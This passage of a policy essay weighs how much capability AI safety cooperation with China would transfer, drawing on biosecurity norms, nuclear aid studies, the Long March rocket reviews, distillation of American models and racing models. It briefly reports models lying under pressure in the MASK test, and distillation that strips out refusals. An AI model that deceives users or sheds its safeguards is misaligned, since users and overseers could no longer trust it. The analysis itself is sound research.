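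They are also an unusual case of influence in both directions. China proposed a model code of conduct to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2015, and the foreign experts helped revise and broaden it. Chinese scientists may take the result more seriously because it did not come from Washington. The work continued through the pandemic, when relations between the Chinese and US governments were very poor.

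The guidelines are voluntary, however, and nobody inspects laboratories for compliance. They were written for institutions to adapt into their own codes, so a university can endorse them without changing any experiments. It is hard to find evidence that any laboratory has refused or redesigned a project because of them. China and other countries asked members of the Convention to endorse the guidelines in 2022, but that year's review conference ended without doing so. So far, the guidelines are good evidence that rivals can agree on standards for responsible science, but only weak evidence of how scientists behave in practice.

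### Gene-edited children

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. The experiment exposed healthy children to unknown and unnecessary risks, since safe and simple ways to prevent infection at birth already existed. Any changes could also pass to their own children.

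Scientists had tried to prevent such an experiment in much the same way as at Asilomar. *Trust in Science* compares the two efforts. In each, informal talks led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a larger conference. The Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to organise the main conference on gene editing, in Washington in December 2015. Its closing statement said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 already prohibited the procedure but carried no criminal penalty.

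He Jiankui had more foreign contact than almost any other Chinese scientist in the field. He took his doctorate at Rice University in Texas, did further research at Stanford and discussed his plans with several American scientists. Some urged him not to go ahead, but none of them alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. He also published ethical principles for gene editing in an American journal, which later retracted them because he had not disclosed his experiment. He had learned both the technique and the language of caution from the same community, but he did not act cautiously when he had a chance at fame.

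His colleagues' reaction was more encouraging. Within a day, more than a hundred Chinese scientists had signed a letter condemning the experiment. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, such criticism is a sign that a norm exists, and years of international meetings may have helped establish it. Most Chinese scientists who could have edited an embryo and used it to start a pregnancy had not done so. The norm had spread widely but could not restrain one determined person, and in this field one person can do the harm it is meant to prevent.

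The scandal led China to change its law. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime of gene editing. Since March 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Further ethical guidelines followed in 2024. International contact had already helped to settle what the rule should be, but the Chinese government added serious penalties only after the experiment had embarrassed it around the world.

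National regulations on laboratory safety likewise came a few months after the SARS accident. Stricter rules do not guarantee safe practice. In November 2026 Chinese authorities dismissed two researchers over the death of a child in a different gene-editing study and barred them from government science projects, according to Fierce Biotech (2026), citing Chinese state media. The penalties show that officials are willing to punish scientists, though they again acted after the harm.

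### Restrictions on joint research

Since the pandemic, the United States has restricted scientific contact with China. In September 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years because it had not handed over laboratory records. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern". This research can make a germ more infectious or deadlier. The two governments renewed their general agreement on science in December 2024, but limited it to basic research.

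Chinese regulations from 2019 require foreign scientists who study human genetic material from China to work with a Chinese partner and usually to get official approval first. The government tightened its rules partly to stop foreigners from taking valuable data.

The American restrictions keep public money away from some risky experiments and reduce the chance that a joint project will pass on a dangerous technique. But they do not stop Chinese laboratories from doing the same experiments with Chinese money, and they leave fewer foreign scientists able to notice poor precautions. Baric could object to the use of level 2 because he knew the field and Shi had disclosed how her group worked.

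## How much capability travels with safety knowledge

The United States restricts joint biology with China partly because a shared project might hand over a dangerous technique. Sharing AI safety work carries the same risk. Scientists who went to Asilomar to discuss containment also learned about joining DNA. Similarly, an AI developer that explains how it makes its models behave may also reveal how it makes them useful. Researchers use the term "capability externality" for a performance gain that a safety technique brings with it. The premise of capability cost is that such gains do not outweigh the added safety. Whether this is true depends partly on how much capability a rival would get by other routes anyway.

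### What a sharer may fear

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, separates four fears about giving technology away that people tend to confuse.

Safety research may make every developer's models more capable, for example by producing a new training method. The leading developer could then keep its lead and still regret the result, because all developers would reach dangerous abilities sooner. This risk can be a reason not to do the research at all, even for a developer working alone.

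Sharing may also narrow a developer's lead over a rival. When the leader describes a method it already uses, its own performance stays the same while the rival catches up a little.

Joint work can expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate what AI-run cyberattacks could do to a country's power stations, researchers need to know where they are vulnerable, and no government wants a rival to know that.

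Finally, contact may give a rival a chance to do harm. The rival could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use, or divert shared computers to its own purposes.

A precaution that addresses one of these fears may do nothing about another. Developing software in the open makes a hidden backdoor easier to find, but it also makes the software available to everyone. Limiting a project to what both countries already know protects the leading country's advantage, but leaves the other less to learn about safety.

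### Safety methods that improved performance

The clearest example is training on human ratings, which OpenAI and DeepMind worked on together in 2017. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI describe applying it to GPT-3. People who compared the answers preferred a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in much the same way, in November 2022.

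Customers and armies want a model that does what they ask, and by that standard the method made GPT-3 much more capable. One could still argue that it added no capability, because GPT-3 already had the knowledge and simply used it badly. The method mostly advanced the whole field. It probably did less to change which developers were ahead, since OpenAI published it and competitors everywhere adopted it.

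Engineers can sometimes separate safety knowledge from capability. *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from a team at Peking University, describes a version of RLHF that collects separate ratings for how helpful and how harmless an answer is. A developer that shared only its harmlessness ratings would teach a rival's model little beyond what to refuse.

Interpretability research aims to explain how models work, but it has also helped researchers build more efficient ones. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small circuits that let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text. If a name has appeared once in full, the circuit helps the model complete it the next time. Within a year, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, by Fu, Dao and colleagues at Stanford, turned this ability into a test for model designs that need less computation. Existing designs of that kind failed the test,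 so the team built one that passed, and a hybrid version generated text 2.4 times as fast as a standard model. A related design, Hyena, matched standard models of the time with a fifth less training computation. Again, anyone could read the Anthropic paper, so no rival gained a special advantage.

Evaluations raise a different problem, because a good test of dangerous knowledge may itself reveal dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. It leaves out questions that experts thought too sensitive to publish and tests related knowledge instead. This made the test safe to share but a less direct measure of dangerous knowledge. Government testers need more detailed questions to find out whether a model could really help someone make a weapon, and they keep those questions private.

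Testers also have to get the best performance out of a model, or they will underestimate it, and the techniques that improve performance in a test work equally well outside it. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised a model's score on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. Bucknall and colleagues use this instruction as their example of a testing technique that developers later built into products. They also warn that a precise measure of a dangerous ability gives a target to anyone who wants to develop that ability.

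#### Safety scores and capability scores

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave dozens of models a general capability score and checked how closely it tracked the models' results on popular safety tests. For one test of moral judgement and one of truthfulness, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two scores rank the models identically. Results on tests of social bias tracked capability much less closely, and on questions about weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

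These figures come from models that are now several generations old. They also compare finished models, so they don't show that a safety technique makes a model more capable. A larger model may simply answer ethics questions better, as it does questions on other subjects. The study is still a useful warning to a developer choosing what to share, because if a safety score mostly reflects capability, a method for raising that score may mostly raise capability.

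A newer test, MASK, suggests that better measurement can reduce the problem. In 2025 Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models neutral factual questions to find out what they believed, then pressed them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Work on honesty in this narrow sense could therefore help a rival's users without making its models more capable. The frontier models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the study, so the study needs repeating with them.

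### Which research gives away least

Bucknall and colleagues consider how the four fears apply to verification methods, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two.

A verification method checks a claim that somebody has already made. For example, a method for confirming how much computing power a developer says it used to train a model does not tell the inspector how to train a better one. Governments can also agree in advance on what inspectors may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

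The remaining difficulties are practical. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its security measures, such as locks and cameras. A partner could build a weakness into the verification method and later use it to fake compliance. To reduce this risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some of the tools barely exist yet. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, for example, mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification still could not handle large language models.

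Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard outline for a frontier safety framework. They mostly codify what all the participants already know, and writing one doesn't require access to anyone else's models. The risk is political, because countries and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own products. Some Chinese firms have done so in telecommunications, though Bucknall and colleagues regard this as the exception.

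Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it has many uses. A cluster of chips that two countries build for safety experiments can also train models for other purposes, though sharing it would let a nervous partner see what the other was doing with it. Shared software for running tests is less worrying, since plenty of similar software already exists.

Evaluations vary most in how much capability they transfer. Two countries can compare methods for detecting false or biased answers without much concern, but tests of hacking ability involve national security. Joint testing may also require giving a rival's staff special access to an unreleased model. These concerns apply to the American hope, in November 2026, of exchanging methods for testing advanced models with China. Officials could safely share the general design of a test, but they would want to withhold the parts that make it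 a good one.

Bucknall and colleagues assess risks but not benefits, so their ranking alone can't show what is worth sharing. A standard outline for safety policies gives away almost no capability, but a company can fill it in without changing what it does. A technique that would make a rival's models reliably refuse to help terrorists might be riskier to share but far more valuable. Several of the researchers also work at organisations that promote or study international cooperation. However, their reasoning is detailed enough to check, and they reject the easy assumption that all safety research is harmless.

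### Peaceful nuclear aid and nuclear weapons

AI safety cooperation is too new for there to be statistics on how much capability it transfers, but civil nuclear aid has a much longer record. From the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and others gave dozens of countries reactors, fuel and training under programmes known as Atoms for Peace. Most of this aid was for energy and research, so it should have given recipients more military capability than safety advice would.

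In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists raised the risk, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

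Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the aid that the International Atomic Energy Agency has given since 1972. The agency offers this aid in return for a promise not to build weapons, which makes it an awkward case for supporters of engagement. Some of the aid relates to the fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use. A country that can enrich uranium for a reactor is well on the way to enriching it for a bomb, and Brown and Kaplow found that fuel-cycle projects had a substantial effect on whether countries sought weapons.

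#### The contrary evidence

Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a different conclusion by asking a narrower question. He compared countries with and without nuclear power stations from 1954 to 2000. In any given year, a country with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. If only running reactors are counted, countries with a reactor had the lower chance, at 0.17 percent compared with 0.25 percent for those without.

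The results are unstable because so few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons. Miller's percentages are based on about 15 weapons programme starts in roughly 6,200 country-years, four of them in countries that had begun a power reactor. After he controlled for wealth and industry, having a reactor raised the odds of a start by about 40 percent, but this effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Having an industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without.

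Miller agrees that reactors give a country technical skills, but he thinks political effects offset this. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit a country that is building nuclear power stations, so a secret weapons project is easier to discover. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because only a dozen countries make the fuel that most reactors need. Governments that wanted to build a bomb in secret often did better without power stations. In 1983 the CIA thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to make weapons by the 1990s, and it largely missed Iraq's later work on enrichment.

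Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that aid can even weaken a weapons programme. Scientists who work with foreigners want to publish, and they can't publish secret research on bombs. They have colleagues abroad who think such work dishonourable and can offer them jobs. Some protest and others leave. Yugoslavia received three research reactors and technology for extracting plutonium when suppliers imposed few controls. In 1964 an American estimate placed it among eleven countries that could soon make nuclear weapons. Its programme eventually collapsed, and Hymans thinks its scientists' foreign ties hastened the collapse.

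He also stresses tacit knowledge. Buying equipment does not give a country the experience to use it well, and Soviet advisers in 1950s China seem to have kept much of their experience to themselves. Matthew Kroenig, who studies transfers of sensitive nuclear technology, draws the opposite lesson, that if a weapons programme lacks hands-on experience, working beside its engineers is the most dangerous kind of help.

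#### Who receives the help

All these statistics are subject to selection bias. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for a research reactor, in which case the ambition causes the aid. Suppliers are also selective. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that they mainly help allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want nuclear weapons whether or not anyone trains its scientists. Researchers can adjust for known rivalries and wars, but they can't measure what a leader privately intended.

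In some of the political scientist Philipp Bleek's models, aid was associated with a *lower* chance of acquiring weapons. He suspected that an omitted factor explained this, since he could not see how aid would have that effect. He may be right, but omitted factors could also explain results that fit what people expect.

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they count different things. Fuhrmann includes training and research reactors, and more than twenty countries in his data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power station. Miller leaves those countries out of his energy group. Together with Brown and Kaplow's result, this suggests that the content of the aid matters more than the amount, and that the main danger is knowledge close to the weapon itself. The evidence does not support a precise estimate of the risk. Hymans says his argument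 hardly applies to India and China, which have enough scientists to withstand losing some.

### Why the rockets failed

In the 1990s American companies gave China advice that was hard to classify as either safety or capability. They had permission to launch commercial satellites on China's Long March rockets, and the rockets kept failing. In January 1995 one carrying a Hughes satellite exploded. In February 1996 another veered off course seconds after lift-off and hit a hillside near the launch site at Xichang, destroying a Space Systems/Loral satellite. China reported six deaths.

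Insurers would not cover further launches until independent experts had reviewed China's explanation of the 1996 crash. Loral led the review, with Hughes staff taking part. Chinese engineers had blamed one part of the guidance unit. The reviewers doubted this and recommended looking at other parts, and the Chinese then found the fault in one of them. Loral had sent China a draft of the report without the required export licence. After the 1995 explosion, Hughes had also discussed weaknesses in the rocket's nose cone with Chinese engineers.

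The advice served a safety purpose, since the rockets were falling on villages. But Long March rockets descend from a Chinese nuclear missile, and making the rockets more reliable can also make the missiles more reliable. The Cox committee, whose charges of nuclear espionage were contentious, concluded that the two companies had helped improve China's rockets. Loral agreed to pay $14 million in fines in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. Neither Loral nor Hughes faced criminal charges.

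Chinese rockets became more reliable. After 1996, the Long March family had no failed launches until 2009. The American advice may have helped, but China also overhauled its quality control after the disasters. Its engineers had the flight data and a strong reason to keep looking, so they would probably have found the fault in the guidance unit themselves. The reviewers may have saved them months, and perhaps kept them from losing another rocket. Nobody has shown publicly that the advice made a particular missile work better.

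Failure analysis is the kind of safety work that is hardest to do without also improving capability, because the failure limits what the machine can do. An American engineer who worked out why a Chinese AI agent keeps deleting its users' files would make the agent both safer and easier to sell. By contrast, advice about whether to launch at all, or how far to keep villages from the launch site, would have protected people without improving the rocket.

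Congress reacted to the affair by putting satellites under the stricter export rules for weapons. European manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and China launched several of them. American companies therefore lost business, while China kept its access to foreign satellites. Whether engaging with a rival AI developer does much harm also depends on what the rival can get elsewhere.

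### What rivals get without engagement

Much AI capability is publicly available. Chinese developers read the same papers as everyone else, and until recently could build on American open-weight models that were among the best available. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at military institutes, described a chatbot for army use that they had built from Meta's Llama, which they could do without speaking to anyone at Meta. Western developers also use Chinese research. DeepSeek published an efficient method of reinforcement learning the same year, and Western developers soon adopted it.

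Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, to lead its basic research on AI. Someone who has spent years training frontier models brings a rival more of this tacit knowledge than it could pick up at workshops. But Chinese developers depend on such hires less than they once did. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

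Scientific contact has also drawn talent to the United States, much as Hymans would predict. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and slightly fewer in the United States. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, opened in 1998, trained many people who later led Chinese AI companies. It also produced residual networks, a 2015 design that made much deeper models practical and that developers in both countries still use.

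#### Distillation

The largest known transfers of capability happen against the developer's wishes. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum on distillation. He accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of disguised accounts to extract capabilities from American models. Anthropic had already blamed DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to The Next Web.

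In a September advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further, describing distillation as the core of the six named companies' strategy and saying that the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies allegedly bought access through a grey market of intermediaries and switched routes when an American developer blocked them. They wanted the models' written reasoning as well as their answers, because it shows a student model how to reach a result.

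American agencies and developers both have reasons to stress the threat, but there is other evidence that distillation is common. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. It is less certain how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole, which the published figures do not measure, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Kratsios himself wrote that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

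He also warned that distillation lets developers strip out safeguards, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A company can copy an American model's programming skill without copying its refusals, so distillation passes on capability without the safety practices that engagement is supposed to spread. If safety talks ended, rivals would still have the capability but even less help in handling it.

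Sharing knowledge with a rival can still do harm even if the rival already steals a lot, particularly if it could not have stolen that knowledge. A rival can learn how a model answers by sending it questions, but not how its developer organised the training or which experiments failed. Engineers could reveal both during a long joint project.

The comparison may also change. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, one of several measures to make the model's reasoning harder to extract, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A bill to sanction companies that extract models' capabilities passed a House committee in April. If such measures work, and developers publish less, engagement will account for a larger share of what rivals learn. A workshop that adds little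 to rivals' capabilities in 2026 could then add more in 2028, even with the same agenda.

### When American collaboration fell

Researchers can estimate what contact contributes by studying what happens when it declines. In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to investigations of many academics with Chinese ties. It made working with China risky for American scientists, for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of Chinese laboratories.

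In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Aghion, Antonin and colleagues used this change to compare Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans to those whose foreign co-authors were in other countries. After the campaign began, the scientists with American ties published work of lower average quality, judged largely by citations, and worked with less prominent co-authors. The declines were largest among the most productive scientists and those in fields that Americans dominated. This is fairly strong evidence that American co-authors gave Chinese researchers something they could not easily replace.

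*Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, reports a different result. Chinese scientists cited American work much less as relations worsened, but the average number of papers by researchers in China did not fall. The two results are compatible. A scientist who loses a good partner may publish just as often but less well, and a national average can hide a decline among scientists with American ties. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because Americans may have stopped citing Chinese colleagues for political reasons.

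American science suffered too. Flynn and colleagues estimate that the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in America fell by 2 to 6 percent, and that Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. Jia, Roberts and colleagues studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health and found that American scientists who had worked with China became less productive than those with partners in other countries.

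These studies measure collaboration across science, most of it unrelated to safety. They probably overstate what a rival would gain from AI safety work, most of which American researchers do without foreign co-authors. But they show that co-authors learn things from each other that readers of their papers don't. That is a reason to be more cautious about a year of joint interpretability work than about a meeting to agree on what counts as an AI incident, even though the joint work would probably teach the rival more about safety.

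## Whether safer technology leads rivals to take more risk

A safety practice that doesn't improve a rival's capabilities could still make the rival more dangerous if the rival responded by taking greater risks. Economists call this response risk compensation.

### Safer cars and faster drivers

In the late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman disputed the estimate in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that drivers weigh the time they save by speeding against the chance of injury, so they speed more when equipment makes crashes less harmful.

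Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that about the same number had died with them. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents increased. Careless driving by protected drivers would produce this pattern, since seat belts don't protect pedestrians. But the result depended heavily on the prediction. Critics objected, for example, that a boom in motorcycling had distorted the figures.

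Later research on ordinary drivers mostly found less compensation. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and they found no significant evidence that people who wore them drove more carelessly.

Compensation seems stronger when a safety feature improves what a driver can do. In a 1980s trial in Munich, taxi drivers with antilock brakes took corners more sharply and had about as many accidents as drivers without them. Competition matters too. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. AI developers are more like racing drivers than commuters,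 because they gain a lot by being slightly faster than a competitor.

### Locks on weapons that stand ready

Feaver (1992), in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, raised a similar worry about sharing coded locks for nuclear weapons. A government that fears theft or mutiny can store its warheads in pieces, or away from its missiles. A thief then gets only part of a weapon, and a disassembled warhead is very unlikely to explode by accident. But the weapons take hours to prepare. Feaver feared that locks would encourage new nuclear states to keep their weapons assembled and ready, by removing one of the main reasons not to.

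However, a lock doesn't stop a leader from ordering a launch after a false alarm. The state could therefore become safer from theft but more likely to start a war by mistake.

The historical record only partly fits Feaver's argument. The Soviet Union stored many warheads apart from their missiles in the early 1960s, and later, with coded locks, kept many missiles ready to launch within minutes. But fear of a surprise American attack would explain that change even without the locks. Pakistan says it has its own coded locks, yet analysts believe it has mostly continued to store warheads separately. Feaver's argument also doesn't apply to a state that already keeps its weapons ready to launch, since adding locks wouldn't be the cause of that readiness.

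### A simple illustration

An example with invented numbers shows when compensation cancels a safety gain. A developer chooses a performance level, p, for its next model. The chance of a serious accident is cp, where c is the amount each unit of performance adds to that chance. An accident wipes out the developer's gains, so its expected payoff is p(1 − cp).

The payoff is highest at p = 1/(2c), where the accident risk is 50 percent whatever c is. If c is 0.1, the developer chooses a performance of 5. If a competitor then teaches it a technique that halves c to 0.05, the developer uses the whole safety gain to raise performance to 10, and the risk stays at 50 percent. The public may even be worse off, because an accident with a more powerful model could do more harm.

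If a chip shortage caps performance at 5, the developer can't use the new technique to build a stronger model, so halving c cuts the risk to 25 percent.

The technique can also make an accident more likely. Suppose there is no chip shortage, but an accident costs the developer a further 5 in fines and lost business. Its payoff becomes p(1 − cp) − 5cp, which is highest at p = (1 − 5c)/(2c). When c is 0.1, the developer chooses 2.5 and accepts a 25 percent risk. If the technique lowers c to 0.05, it chooses 7.5 and accepts 37.5 percent. The developer had kept p low to avoid the extra loss, and the technique makes that loss less likely at any given p.

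With both the extra loss and the chip shortage, the risk rises at first and then falls:

| Danger per unit of performance (c) | Performance chosen | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.067 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 5 | 12.5% |

A technique that removes a third of the danger makes this developer more likely to have an accident, while one that removes three-quarters halves the risk. These results assume that each extra unit of performance is worth as much as the last. If customers eventually had little use for more performance, the developer would keep part of the gain as safety.

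### Models of races between rivals

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and several colleagues have studied the same problem with competitors included. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents one of their models, in which companies choose between safety and performance while trying to beat each other. If caution is what limits the companies' performance, competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough. If more performance would already be prohibitively expensive, every safety improvement reduces the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are already careless, because they can't respond to it by taking less care.

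In this model, a breakthrough can raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to apply in practice. However, the performance limit may not hold, because the same research may help engineers exceed it.

Export controls might act as such a limit for Chinese developers, which would make it safer to share safety methods with them. But expensive chips can leave less money for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) modelled competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors were alike, higher chip prices made them safer only if extra spending raised performance faster than it raised safety.

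#### When a safety gain backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by chance in each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has reached level 2, deploy a weaker version it understands better. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, so both states have a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which represents the enmity between the two states.

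In one example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. If the most powerful versions have less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys them, both states deploy them immediately. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can wait. Above 20 percent, both can wait. A shared technique that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy immediately, which would raise the overall risk of disaster. These are the safest outcomes the model allows, and real rivals might not reach them.

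In the model, states with greater enmity deploy dangerous versions even when the risk is high, so they have less caution to give up when the technology becomes safer. Sharing safety knowledge is therefore more likely to reduce the risk between bitter rivals than between mild ones. Improving relations is still worthwhile, because enmity itself never reduces the risk and often increases it.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can make a technology much safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major armies have held back from using partly because of the danger of mistakes. A modest safety improvement could persuade a government that such weapons were safe enough to use even though serious risks remained. But while researchers wait, a rival already using the technology goes without the protection their results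 could provide.

The effect of sharing research also depends on what the research improves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms race if such a disaster is unlikely, but if it is likely enough, they can hold each other to the pace of safety research because neither wants to lose its future profits.

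In the simplest version, the danger is a constant, h, whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate a with its own capability and shrink at rate b with its rival's, and safety research moves at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Lasting restraint is possible only if h is at least (1 − g)(a − b). If a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5, so a technique that cut h from 0.9 to 0.4 would make lasting restraint impossible. But if safety research sped up to g = 0.7, the threshold would fall to 0.3 and restraint would be possible again, because a firm that kept pace with safety research would give up less growth.

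On this account, making an overreaching model less dangerous can encourage a race, while speeding up safety research as a whole discourages one. The distinction is hard to apply because a good interpretability tool might do both.

#### How far ahead the leader is

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports Anthropic's case for engaging from a large lead only under some conditions. A laggard tends to wait if it has no realistic chance of winning or would find losing tolerable. The danger comes from a laggard that would hate to lose and has a reasonable chance of winning if it cuts corners. Such a rival becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then compete with a version of the technology it understands better. Technical help could then reduce the risk even though it narrowed the lead.

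Chinese developers are roughly six to nine months behind, which may well be close enough to have a chance of winning. It is much harder to judge whether they or their government would regard losing as a catastrophe. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results as a simple argument for helping either competitor, and think it may be better to build institutions that reduce enmity.

Rivals' beliefs about the capability gap between them can matter as much as its size. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state may neglect safety because it overestimates its rival, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. But accurate information can also make both sides less careful if it shows that the race is close. In their model, public knowledge of each side's capability is safer than secrecy unless a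 small lead is almost enough to win.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger hidden lead before its competitor reacts. Firms in the model need to trust each other to stop when stopping is in their interest. With too little trust, they race until disaster strikes. Contact that lets rivals check each other's progress could therefore make them safer without passing on any safety technique.

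A leader could also offer a deal, described in Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small.

Most of these models have two competitors, but China alone has dozens of developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share of those resources on speed. Two developers that agree to use a safeguard cautiously might still abandon the agreement because of a third.

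### Evidence from people and companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing 338 online participants, who acted as companies and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more, but each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything. For someone who always chose unsafe development, this chance reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

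People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent, so there was no sign that they responded to the lower risk by acting less safely. A winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 30 percent chance of losing everything in the 60 percent group and a 45 percent chance in the 90 percent group. Behaviour differed more in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, so a very large improvement in safety may change behaviour more.

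Participants responded more to their competitors than to the level of danger. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so or when they had fallen behind. The researchers had not planned the analyses that found these patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings, and nobody made the technology safer partway through a race, as engagement is meant to do. The experiment is modest evidence that fear of a rival drives recklessness more than the level of danger does.

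Evidence of risk compensation at a real company would start with a dated decision to hold back a model because of a particular danger. The company would then adopt a new safeguard and release the model, and managers would cite the safeguard as the reason. This would show that the safeguard had led the company to do something riskier, but not that the added risk had cancelled out the safeguard's protection. To establish that, researchers would also need to know how often the model caused harm, how many people used it and what the company would have done without the safeguard.

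Companies do justify releases by pointing to their safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy allowed it to release such a model only with stricter protections, so it added these, including filters to block dangerous answers, and released the model. The safeguards made the model safer, but nobody outside the company can say whether the overall risk was higher than if Anthropic had not released it.

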